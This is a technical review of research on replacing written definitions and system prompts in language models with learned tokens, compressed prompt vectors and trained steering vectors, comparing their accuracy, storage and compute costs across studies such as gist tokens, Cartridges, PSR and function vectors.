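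Many of the synonyms seem to come from the existing word whose embedding was the starting point for training. For the short-answer word, which started from "accurate", Gemma suggested "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For the "like" word, which started from "single", it suggested "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Training changed what these words made Gemma do, but its synonyms did not change to match. Park and colleagues had better results with words that started from "general". Mistral's synonyms for the child-friendly word included "childlike" and "simple", though it also invented terms such as "poornessily" to explain it.

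*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, acknowledges that the conditions for accurate self-descriptions are unknown and suggests that accurate ones may be less likely for behaviours not tied to particular words. Those behaviours would include most teaching techniques, so asking a model to explain its word for recasting would be a useful further test.

### Several learned words in one sentence

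If learned tokens behave like words, people should be able to combine them. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, one each for answers that were short, that contained more numbers, and that a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. When a training answer had several of these qualities, the request included the corresponding words. With all three words in the prompt, 39% of Gemma's answers were short enough, 47% had enough numbers and 67% were probable enough. The harmonic mean of these rates was 0.48, compared with 0.39 when the prompt contained five examples instead. The learned words' advantage came from the probability condition, which is hard to convey through examples, while the examples worked better for short answers alone.

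Combining words that were trained separately is harder. When Hewitt and colleagues trained words with only one sentence pattern, the words closed 101% of the gap in that pattern, 75% when the request was reworded and 52% when it asked for two concepts at once. Training with more patterns raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%. Park and colleagues put both of their words in one prompt and got fairly short answers, but the gap closed for child-friendliness fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. Short answers may leave less room to explain things to a child, and the study did not test whether written instructions for both qualities would have done better.

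In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) first train one token per behaviour to reproduce the effect of a written instruction, such as answering in French or using 50 to 70 words. They then freeze those tokens and train an "and" token on pairs of them to combine them. Software can check all the behaviours, so the results don't depend on a judge model. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every request in combinations that included behaviours left out of the "and" token's training.

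| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Learned tokens side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Learned tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned tokens with the learned "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Learned tokens, learned "and" and instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |
| Steering vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Here the learned "and" did better than written instructions at combining three behaviours, although it had never joined three in training. On Llama and Gemma models, the tokens did about as well as instructions or slightly worse, and using both together usually helped. With four behaviours on the larger Qwen3-14B, the tokens satisfied all four requests 53.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for instructions. Changing the order of the tokens changed their success rate by 60 percentage points on average.

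The steering vectors are probably less weak than their near-zero scores suggest. The few answers that met the requests averaged only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, which suggests that the steering strength was too high or the vectors were otherwise poorly suited to the task. An exact word count is also hard to hit by adding a constant vector.

### A learned token compared with a steering vector

A learned token and a steering vector can contain the same number of values, but they affect the model differently. The token's embedding enters at the first layer, at one position in the text, and is processed by every layer. Later tokens can therefore attend to it selectively, as they do to a written definition, whereas a fixed vector added at a middle layer shifts every token's activations by the same amount.

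The learned token also takes in information from earlier words, so putting "not" before it can change its effect on later tokens. Park and colleagues asked Mistral to explain language processing, using a learned token for "child-friendly" first alone, then after "not", and then after "anti-". The explanations became progressively more technical. To do the same with a steering vector, the user would have to find a suitable negative strength.

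The evidence for negation is weaker than this example suggests. Hewitt and colleagues scored a negated word by how little of the behaviour appeared, so a model that ignored the whole request would have scored about 100%. Words trained with one sentence pattern scored 76%, so "not" often failed to cancel the word's usual effect. Including negated requests in training raised the score to 89%.

A learned token has no strength to tune when it is used, but training it requires some tuning. Hewitt and colleagues found that some embeddings grew unusually long, and tried a penalty to keep the length near 1. With several sentence patterns in training, the penalty improved results for single words but reduced the score for two words together from 76% to 54%. Training a token also requires computing gradients through the whole model, which a difference in means avoids.

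The learned token is part of the text, so a user's message can probably override it, as Wu and colleagues found with written prompts. The studies of learned tokens did not test this.

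## Long prompts compressed into a single vector

The learned token for recasting stood for one concept. Developers often give a model much longer instructions, such as a system prompt of hundreds or thousands of tokens that sets out a role, a tone and a list of rules. If one vector could replace such a prompt without changing the model's answers, it could probably replace a written definition too.

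Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 130,000 examples, inserting an extra "gist" token after each instruction. They blocked later tokens from attending to the instruction, so the model could use it only through the gist token's activations. The trained model could compress a new instruction in one pass. On human-written instructions averaging 26 tokens, raters preferred its answers 52.3% of the time over those of a model that saw the full text. A second model, FLAN-T5-XXL, did worse, at 40.6%, and sometimes lost exact wording. For example, it answered "Culture" when it had to choose from a list of categories that included "Arts & Culture".

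A gist token takes up more space than a single input embedding because the model keeps the token's activations from every layer. In LLaMA-7B, these activations come to about 262,000 numbers, compared with 4,096 for the embedding.

### How much text one vector can hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text fits into one embedding. They froze the model, placed a trainable vector before a text and adjusted the vector until the model predicted the text. They had to train a separate vector for each text, which took 10 to 20 minutes for the longest texts on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

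With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to predict at least 99% of the tokens in texts of up to 1,568 tokens. The much smaller Pythia-160M managed only 80 tokens. There is a simple upper limit on the number of tokens L:

L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, b the number of bits per entry and |V| the size of the vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is 4,096 × 16 / 16.97, or about 3,860 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues also tried random words, which the model can't guess from context, and fit 792 tokens into one vector, about a fifth of the limit. A 500-token definition should therefore fit easily.

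The 99% figure comes from a test in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the remaining errors were mostly in the first two tokens, after which the model's own text diverged from the original. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly with this help but reproduced only 0.4% without it. In another set, accuracy was above 99.9% with help and averaged 40% without it. The large spread around that average suggests that most texts were reproduced either almost perfectly or hardly at all.

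Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened the target text one token at a time, adding each token only after the model could reproduce all the earlier ones. Their vectors stored an average of 1,438 tokens perfectly without any help, so the capacity is real, though slightly lower than the original figure.

### Reciting a text and applying it

A vector trained to store a definition makes the model write out that definition. To replace the definition in a prompt, the vector would have to make the model respond as if it had read the definition. For example, a vector that stores the definition of recasting pushes the model towards "Recasting is a technique in which…", but the teacher needs the model to recast the pupil's sentence. Training for storage never includes a pupil's sentence, so it does not favour such a reply.

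The vectors also suggest that storage doesn't depend on meaning. When Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors on the same text from different random starts, the vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Points on the line between two vectors for the same text reproduced it with errors.

Tarasov and colleagues tested how a stored vector affects other tasks. They put it before multiple-choice questions and left the original text in the prompt, so the model still had all the information. Accuracy fell moderately. When the model had to write its answers, its performance collapsed almost completely. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored the model's abilities. The vector drew 20–60% of the attention in intermediate layers, which was another possible cause, but the late layers where it drew the most attention had little effect on performance.

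In *Memory Tokens* (2025), Sastre and Rosá proposed that a system that retrieves documents could insert one such vector per passage in place of the text. They acknowledged that the model would first need a way to use the vectors for more than reconstructing the text.

### One token for a system prompt

In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) train a token both to store a prompt and to take its place. They argue that a vector trained for storage combines the content of a text with a hidden instruction to repeat it, and they try to separate the two. The model's weights stay frozen.

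1. They train a "repeat" token that makes the model reproduce whatever text comes before it. This uses about a gigabyte of text and happens once per model.
2. For each system prompt, they train a new token so that the new token followed by the repeat token reproduces the prompt. The repeat token supplies the instruction, leaving the new token to supply the content.
3. They also train the new token to have the same effect on answers as the prompt. The model answers a user's question with the full prompt in place. The new token then replaces the prompt, and training brings the model's probabilities for each next token closer to the original ones.

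The last two steps run together, with the loss

L = (1 − λ)·L_repeat + λ·L_answers

where λ is 0.9, so most of the weight is on the answers. L_answers measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. (Other methods imitate a prompt's effect on the activations instead.) The user's questions need no model answers written by people, and 100 to 180 questions are enough. Afterwards, the new token works without the repeat token.

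The researchers tested role-playing prompts of about 337 tokens, which describe a character, and a maths prompt of about 1,584 tokens, which contains worked examples. The role-playing score is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer by GPT-4, and the maths score is accuracy on GSM8K. The last column gives the new token's improvement over no prompt as a share of the full prompt's improvement.

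| Model and task | No prompt | Full prompt | Storage token | New token | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, role-playing | 17.7 | 47.6 | 0.1 | 46.7 | 97% |
| Llama 1B, maths | 42.0 | 43.6 | 2.3 | 43.0 | 62% |
| Llama 3B, role-playing | 41.8 | 65.4 | 18.1 | 66.5 | 105% |
| Llama 3B, maths | 70.2 | 74.3 | 3.0 | 74.4 | 101% |
| Llama 8B, role-playing | 60.4 | 69.3 | 21.4 | 66.2 | 65% |
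| Llama 8B, maths | 73.7 | 82.0 | 2.5 | 81.7 | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B, role-playing | 38.8 | 94.5 | 52.2 | 92.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 70.0 | 82.4 | 64.2 | 83.2 | 106% |

Dong and colleagues report that the new token keeps 98.9% of the full prompt's performance on average. That measure is too generous, because having no prompt at all keeps 74% by the same calculation. It is more informative to measure how much of the prompt's improvement over no prompt the token keeps, and this share is about 97% or higher in six of the eight cases. In one of the other two, maths on the 1B model, the prompt adds only 1.6 points, so the percentage means little. The shortfall in the other, role-playing on the 8B model, looks real, since the share is 58% when calculated from a second judge model's scores.

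The storage token, trained only to reproduce the prompt, usually did far worse than no prompt. Adding the repeat token did not fix this by itself. On the 8B model, a token trained only on the first two steps still scored about 2.5 in maths. Training on answers alone gave 76.6, and adding it to the first two steps gave 81.7. So most of the benefit comes from matching answers, and separating content from the instruction to repeat it helps only when the token is also trained to match answers.

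The researchers also claim compression of up to 3,000 times, based on a different test in which the model continues Harry Potter dialogues after reading several long examples. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the real reply. A token trained on four examples scored 18.2, compared with 26.1 for the full text of two examples, the longest uncompressed prompt they report. A token trained on two examples scored 20.3, which is also better than the text it replaced. A faithful copy of a prompt should do about as well as the prompt, so the token may also have learned something about the task from the training questions.

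These tests suit a single token fairly well. The role-playing characters include Jack Sparrow, whom the models already know, and the maths examples mainly show how to set out an answer. Sastre and Rosá's token for a fictional tower lost the invented facts, and the new method has not been given an equivalent test. The training and test questions also came from the same datasets, whereas a written definition has to work on requests nobody anticipated.

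### Keeping many vectors

If one vector can't hold enough usable detail, a larger set of vectors might. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) compress documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens into a trained attention cache. At every layer, a model's attention cache stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. The model uses the key to compute attention weights, and the value carries the information that attention passes on. The trained cache has the same format but far fewer positions, typically between 128 and 8,192.

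When the cache was trained to predict the document's text, the model memorised the document almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but it answered other kinds of questions poorly. The researchers then had the model write questions and answers about parts of the document, and trained the cache so that the model's next-token probabilities would match those it gave with the document in its prompt. The model then did as well on average with the cache as with the full text, using 38.6 times less memory. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, fell only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the cache grew from 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes.

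As with single tokens, training on answers produces something the model can use, rather than the recitation that comes from training on the text alone. Training one cache for an 8-billion-parameter Llama takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors, though. That makes sense for a long document that many people will ask about, but hardly for a definition of a few paragraphs.

### The cost of a 500-token definition

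Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the dimensions needed to compare a definition with a steering vector. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, 4 key-value heads per layer and 256 numbers per head, and its activations have 2,304 numbers. For each token of the definition, the attention cache stores

26 × 2 × 4 × 256 = 53,248 numbers

where the 2 is for the key and the value. A 500-token definition therefore takes up 26,624,000 numbers, about 11,556 times as many as one steering vector. At two bytes per number, that is 53 megabytes against 4.6 kilobytes.

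A learned token falls between the two. Its embedding has 2,304 numbers, but after the model processes it, the token takes up one position in the cache, which holds 53,248 numbers.

The ratio of 11,556 overstates how much the saving usually matters. The model's 2.6 billion parameters take up about 5.2 gigabytes at the same precision, so the definition adds only 1%. When stored outside the model as plain text, the definition is smaller than the vector, because 500 tokens of English take up roughly 2 kilobytes.

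Prompts have other advantages. Anyone can write a definition, correct one sentence of it and paste it into a different model. A compact stand-in has to be trained or searched for again, with new examples, whenever the definition or the model changes. The user also needs access to the model's embeddings or activations, which commercial APIs usually don't provide.

### When compression pays

A handle pays for itself in computation after

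N = B / s

requests, where B is the work needed to make it and s is the work it saves per request. Dong and colleagues put the cost of training one token at about 3,894.5 trillion operations and the saving at 8.1 trillion per request, so N is about 481. This excludes the one-time training of the repeat token. It also assumes that the model processes the whole prompt again for every request.

Prompt caching avoids most of that repetition by saving the prompt's attention cache and reusing it. Mu and colleagues found that, for their short instructions, caching reduced the work from 915 to 553 billion operations. Replacing the instruction with a gist token reduced it only to 552 billion and took about 1% less time than caching.

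A rough calculation for Gemma-2-2B shows the same effect. Suppose someone makes a difference-in-means vector from 144 texts of 128 tokens each, then tries 14 strengths on five questions, with answers of 128 tokens. The model processes about 27,400 tokens, not counting the work of writing the texts and judging the answers. Without caching, the vector saves 500 tokens per request, so it takes 55 requests to save as many tokens as the model processed to make and tune it.

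With caching, the model no longer reprocesses the definition, but each new token still attends to it. That takes about 106 million operations across the 26 layers, compared with 4 to 5 billion for the rest of the model, so the definition adds 2–3% to the computation per token. For a request with 200 tokens of question and answer, the vector saves about as much computation as processing 5 tokens, and N rises from 55 to about 5,500.

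Both figures apply only if the vector works as well as the definition. On AxBench, a difference-in-means vector did far worse than a prompt on this model, and using the vector for more requests does not make up for worse answers.

Memory is a stronger reason to compress definitions when a service must keep many of them ready at once. Users can share one cached definition, but 100 different definitions would take up 5.3 gigabytes on Gemma-2-2B, slightly more than the model itself. 100 learned tokens would take up about 11 megabytes of cache, and 100 steering vectors would take up less than half a megabyte.

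## Steering trained to copy a prompt

Dong and colleagues trained a token to copy a system prompt's effect on a model's answers. A prompt also changes the activations at every layer and every token of an answer, and these changes are a far more detailed training target than the answers alone. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained steering vectors to copy them. The best version of their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), scored higher than written prompts on two of three benchmarks.

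### What a prompt changes at each token

To measure a prompt's effect, the researchers have the model write an answer with an instruction in place, such as one to flatter the user. They then run the model on the same question and the same answer without the instruction. At a given layer, the effect on token i of the answer is

Δ_i = h_i (with the instruction) − h_i (without it)

Adding Δ_i to token i's activation without the instruction gives its activation with the instruction. Prompting therefore amounts to steering with a different vector at each token.

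Ordinary steering adds the same vector αz everywhere. It could copy the prompt's effect at that layer if two assumptions held:

1. Every Δ_i lies along one direction, so that Δ_i = c_i·z for some number c_i.
2. Every Δ_i has the same length, so that ‖Δ_i‖ = ‖Δ_j‖ for any two tokens.

The measurements contradict the assumption of equal length. On Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to flatter changed some tokens a lot and others hardly at all. The changes were largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. Other models and traits showed similar patterns.

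Heyman and Vandeputte keep the single direction but assume only that one can compute the size of the change from the token's own activation before steering. PSR therefore changes an activation h to

h′ = h + α·λ(h)·z

λ(h) = max(0, h·w + b)

Training learns the direction z, the vector w and the number b, while the user sets the overall strength α.

Suppose a model's activations have three numbers, and an instruction adds (0, 4, 0) at tokens with activation (1, 1, 0) and nothing at tokens with activation (0, 1, 0). If the two kinds of token are equally common, the best constant vector is the average, (0, 2, 0). This is half of what the instruction adds at (1, 1, 0), and it also changes (0, 1, 0), which the instruction leaves alone. PSR with z = (0, 1, 0), w = (4, 0, 0) and b = 0 reproduces the instruction's effect exactly, because λ is 4 at (1, 1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1, 0).

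CLAS also computes a strength from each activation, but it keeps its direction fixed and learns from desired answers. PSR learns both the direction and the strength. Its main training objective minimises the squared difference between h′ and the activation produced when the instruction is in the prompt. An alternative objective makes the instructed answer more probable. PSR can act at one layer or at all of them, with a separate z, w and b for each layer.

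For personas, training uses only answers that judge models rate as coherent and as following the instruction. Because this filter removes the prompt's failures, the trained steering can do better than the prompt it copies.

### Personas and AxBench concepts

The persona test covers three traits, which are evil, flattery and hallucination. Each trait has five instructions that elicit it, 20 questions for training and 20 for testing. The researchers adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the two sets of answers showed the trait, scored out of 100. All the trained vectors in the table were trained to copy activations.

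| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| One layer, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, trained constant vector | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, trained constant vectors | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

PSR at all layers beat the prompt on every model, though only by about one point on the two Llama models. It scored roughly two to three times as high as a difference-in-means vector at one layer.

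Varying the steering strength by token accounts for only part of this gain. When steering was applied at one layer, it raised the average over the three models from 52.1 to 67.5. When steering was applied at all layers, the averages were nearly equal, at 90.2 for constant vectors and 90.9 for PSR. Most of the improvement over a difference in means came from training the vectors to copy the prompt's effect and from steering every layer.

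On AxBench, PSR at all layers scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompts. The gain came from the concept rating, which rose from 0.719 with prompts to 1.064 with PSR on the 2B model, and from 1.055 to 1.202 on the 9B model. The rating for answering the question fell from 1.760 to 1.427 on the 2B model and from 1.858 to 1.743 on the 9B model. This trade-off raises the overall score because AxBench rewards the concept in every answer, but someone who wants the concept only where it helps might prefer the prompt.

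On the 9B model, a single constant vector trained to copy the prompt's activations did surprisingly well, scoring 0.903, slightly above one-layer PSR and the best RePS vector at that layer. The same training scored only 0.311 on the 2B model, where one-layer PSR did best when trained on the answers instead, scoring 0.618. The two training objectives therefore seem to need testing on each model.

### Formatting instructions, and why some need more than a direction

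The third benchmark, IFEval, uses instructions that a script can check, such as writing in lowercase, avoiding commas or putting the whole answer in quotation marks. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied. These vectors were trained to make the instructed answers more probable, which usually worked better on IFEval than training them to copy activations.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
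|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| One layer, constant vector | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One layer, PSR | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, PSR | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt and one-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Varying the strength at each token made a large difference here. A constant vector at one layer had almost no effect on three of the four models, while PSR at the same layer brought compliance to between 55% and 66%. This is probably because many formats matter only at certain points. For example, an answer in quotation marks needs one mark at the start and one at the end, and a constant push towards quotation marks would spoil the text in between.

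Prompting still led by almost 14 percentage points on Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the four models. This is partly because PSR learns a single direction for each kind of instruction, and five of the 12 kinds take an argument. For example, PSR uses the same direction for "Include two sections" and a request for three sections.

At test time the prompt doesn't include the instruction, so it doesn't include the number of sections either. The model therefore has the same activation h whether the user wants two sections or three. PSR then computes the same λ(h) and adds the same multiple of z, so the output can't depend on the number. A separate vector for "three sections" would solve this, but the user would then need one for every number. A definition in the prompt avoids the problem because later tokens can attend directly to the word "three". Many written definitions contain details like this,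 such as the number of days in a refund rule.

When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five kinds of instruction that take arguments, all-layer PSR outperformed prompts on the three smaller models by 5 to 11 points. On Gemma-2-9B the prompt still did better, at 85.4% to 78.1%, so missing arguments explain only about half the gap. For several kinds of instruction, training barely reduced the difference between PSR's activations and the prompt's. The researchers take this as a sign that these instructions change activations along more than one direction, and suggest allowing several.

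PSR also worked well alongside the prompt, raising compliance on Gemma-2-9B from 85.7% to 93.1%. Combining the two doesn't shorten the prompt, because the instruction stays in it. It also made answers less coherent on some models, including Mistral, where coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

### How close the copy comes

A steered model can show the right trait without having activations like those the prompt produces. To compare the two, Heyman and Vandeputte measured

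error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steering‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

An exact copy has an error of 0, and an unsteered model has an error of 1.

For flattery on Llama-3.2-3B, all-layer PSR had a lower error from layer 10 onwards than a second instruction asking for the same trait in different words. PSR was trained on all five instructions with no information about which one was in use, so it probably learned something like their average effect. That would explain part of the lower error, because an average is usually closer to each of its members than the members are to one another.

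The one-layer methods had errors above 1 at the layer where they acted, which means their activations there were further from the prompted model's than an unsteered model's would have been. The error fell below 1 in later layers, so those layers evidently turned an unnatural change into something more like the prompt's effect.

Very different vectors can also produce similar activations. At all layers, constant steering and PSR both came close to the prompt's activations, but their vectors at each layer had low cosine similarity. So one can't treat the vector at a given layer as the model's own direction for flattery, even when the steering as a whole copies the prompt well.

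All-layer PSR is larger than an ordinary steering vector. On Gemma-2-2B, with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation, it needs

26 × (2 × 2,304 + 1) = 119,834 numbers

This is 52 times the size of one vector, but only about as much as the attention cache stores for 2.25 tokens of text, and far less than it stores for a 500-token definition.

### Steering one token and then stopping

A prompt influences a model's answer through attention to the prompt's tokens. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether steering could work the same way, by changing one existing token and letting attention carry the effect to the answer.

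They begin with a single attention head. The token that is reading from the context has a vector called a query, q, and each token j in the context has a key k_j and a value v_j. The head's output is a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ a_j·v_j / Σ a_j, where a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. Suppose that the user's message ends with token t and that a one-token prompt p follows it. A changed version of t can replace both tokens if it has

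weight = a_t + a_p

value = (a_t·v_t + a_p·v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

For example, let t have weight 1 and value 2, and let p have weight 3 and value 6. The other tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. With p, the output is (4×1 + 1×2 + 3×6)/8 = 3. Without p, the changed token needs weight 4 and value 5 to give the same output, (4×1 + 4×5)/8 = 3.

One added vector r has to produce both the new weight and the new value. This is possible if some direction z changes the weight of t without changing its value, which means that W_V·z = 0 and q·(W_K·z) ≠ 0, where W_V and W_K are the matrices that turn activations into values and keys. One can then choose an r that gives the right value and add the multiple of z that gives the right weight.

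The match holds for one query, but every later token has its own query. Suppose the next token's query gives t and p a weight of 2 each and leaves everything else unchanged. With the prompt, the output is (4×1 + 2×2 + 2×6)/8 = 2.5. If r still multiplies the weight of t by 4, the changed token has weight 8 and value 5, and the output is (4×1 + 8×5)/12, or about 3.67.

The match holds only if changes to the query keep the relevant weights in proportion. With one prompt token and one steered token, it can fail along at most two directions. Each further prompt token can add another direction, because its key may differ from the others in a new way. A head in Gemma-2-2B has 256 dimensions, so a 500-token definition could cover all of them, leaving no change in the query for which the proof guarantees an exact match. The error need not be large, since it grows at most in proportion to how far the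 query moves along these directions. But in tests on OLMo 3 7B, errors tended to increase with the length of the prompt. They also increased with the number of steered tokens, so steering more of the text did not solve the problem.

The proof holds everything outside the head fixed. In a real layer, the same r has to work for every head, and Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which each has a solution but no single r works for both. The theorem shows how a vector can reproduce a prompt's effect in a narrow setting, but the right r depends on the message and prompt, so the theorem doesn't provide a vector that one could save and reuse.

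For practical use, they use ordinary difference-in-means vectors. The main text describes these as highly correlated with the vectors from the construction, though the appendix reports only partial alignment. Their method, Prefix Steering, steers only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four.

They tested it on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, writing the final answer to a maths problem in a box, and writing it as plain text. For each method, they picked the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's normal accuracy.

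Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering the whole answer, and it usually reduced accuracy less. In some cases, steering the whole answer gave more control. Whether steering or prompting worked better depended on the task. Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. The instruction to write plain text went against the models' tendency to box mathematical answers.

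The researchers tried only four strengths for additive vectors, each ten times the one before, which may have favoured brief steering. Steering the whole answer could well work best at a strength between two of these, since steering too strongly does damage at every token.

The results on answer formats are the most interesting for replacing definitions, because the final answer comes after the reasoning, long after steering has ended. Later tokens may keep attending to the changed activation, as they would to a prompt, or steering may change the first few words and the rest may follow from those. When the researchers steered OLMo on a request for drug synthesis instructions, its answer began with "Sorry" and continued as a refusal, which the opening word alone might explain. The experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations.

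Each prompt in this study was one or two sentences long, such as "Respond politely and respectfully." Brief steering has therefore not yet been tested on the long definitions that the theory suggests are hardest to match. Zhu and Zhu also call for tests on tasks that need control at several stages, such as following a tutoring method.

### Prompts and vectors as shifts in the same odds

Prompts and steering vectors might be equivalent in a looser sense than producing the same activations, if both change the probability of a behaviour according to the same rule. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule. It uses "belief" for the probability that a model assigns to a concept, such as a persona, given its input. In this account, examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, and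 a steering vector changes its prior probability (its probability before any evidence).

The prompts in this work contain N worked examples, all of which fit the concept. With steering strength α, the account predicts

log-odds = b + a·α + γ·Nˢ

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the concept's probability and the probability of its absence. They equal b without examples or steering, a measures how strongly the vector affects them, and γ measures how strongly the examples do. The exponent s is below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before.

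As an illustration with invented values, let b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and s = 0.5. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 98.2% |

Steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every row, but the change in probability ranges from about 10 to 38 percentage points. A vector can therefore look weak with one prompt and powerful with another, even if its underlying effect is constant. In this example, steering at strength 1 is worth 12 examples at the halfway point, since the model reaches 50% with 4 examples instead of 16. In general, the number of examples needed to reach 50% is

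N* = (−(b + a·α) / γ)^(1/s)

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, asking whether it would say a given statement. They used a difference-in-means vector, up to 128 examples and five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. It also predicted the halfway points, with a correlation of 0.97. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the rest, so the vectors weren't simply making one of the two words more likely.

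The fit is impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers per concept, but it applies to averages over many questions. Tan and colleagues found many individual questions that vectors moved the wrong way, which could not happen if a vector always added the same amount to the log-odds. The formula may therefore describe how often a vector succeeds but not its effect on an individual request.

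It also holds only within a limited range of steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. It provides no way to count a written definition, since N is a number of examples. A definition might have the same effect as a large amount of evidence, but this study did not test one.

### Does a successful vector recreate the prompt's state?

A vector and a prompt could shift the odds equally but change the model's internal processing differently. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which stand in for a series of worked examples in a prompt.

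A prompt might list ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by an eleventh English word for the model to translate. To build a function vector, researchers also make a version with the translations shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". They then copy the outputs of individual attention heads from the correct prompt into the shuffled one to find the heads that most improve the answer. The function vector is those heads' combined average output at the last token, here taken over 45 correct prompts. Adding it to the last token of a shuffled prompt can restore the right translation.

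If the vector works by recreating the state that correct examples produce, then copying the last token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled prompt, at the layer where the vector works, should also restore the answer. The vector should also still work when its length is about the same as that of the difference between the two prompts' activations.

Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model. The Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and the Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. They measured how much each change raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer, and scaled the gains so that this one equaled 1.

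| Change to the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activations, chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Both predictions failed. The vectors worked only because they were enormous, at 77 times the natural difference on Qwen and 26 times on Llama.

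On Qwen, the vector's direction wasn't very important either. Three other vectors of the same length, including a function vector for a different task, had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, slightly more than the correct vector. A random vector had an effect of only 0.175. On Llama, none of the four alternatives had an effect above 0.085, so the direction clearly mattered there.

The one-layer replacement may have failed because the chosen layers, 7 and 8, are early in the model. The last token may not have gathered much from the examples by then, and later layers still attend to the shuffled ones. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the correct state may form later or across several tokens. They studied only one task and layer per model, picked because steering worked well there. In these two cases, the experiment does rule out that the function vector succeeds by reproducing the correct prompt's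 activation at that layer.

For comparison, the researchers also produced a case where an edit does change the state a model works from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow moves through a puzzle with eight states and write the state after each move. They then edited the activation at the latest written state to represent a different state, leaving the text unchanged. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for control edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match.

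A function vector for one version of the puzzle also produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases. However, only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the small set of directions that the successful edit used. The outputs alone would not have shown this difference between the two methods.

The difference matters when a task changes slightly. In an experiment on word tasks, Shih and colleagues kept the task but assigned new labels to the answers. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The vector's effect did not switch with the labels, and part of it kept favouring the old label. A stand-in for a definition could fail in the same way when a user asks for the same concept in a new form.

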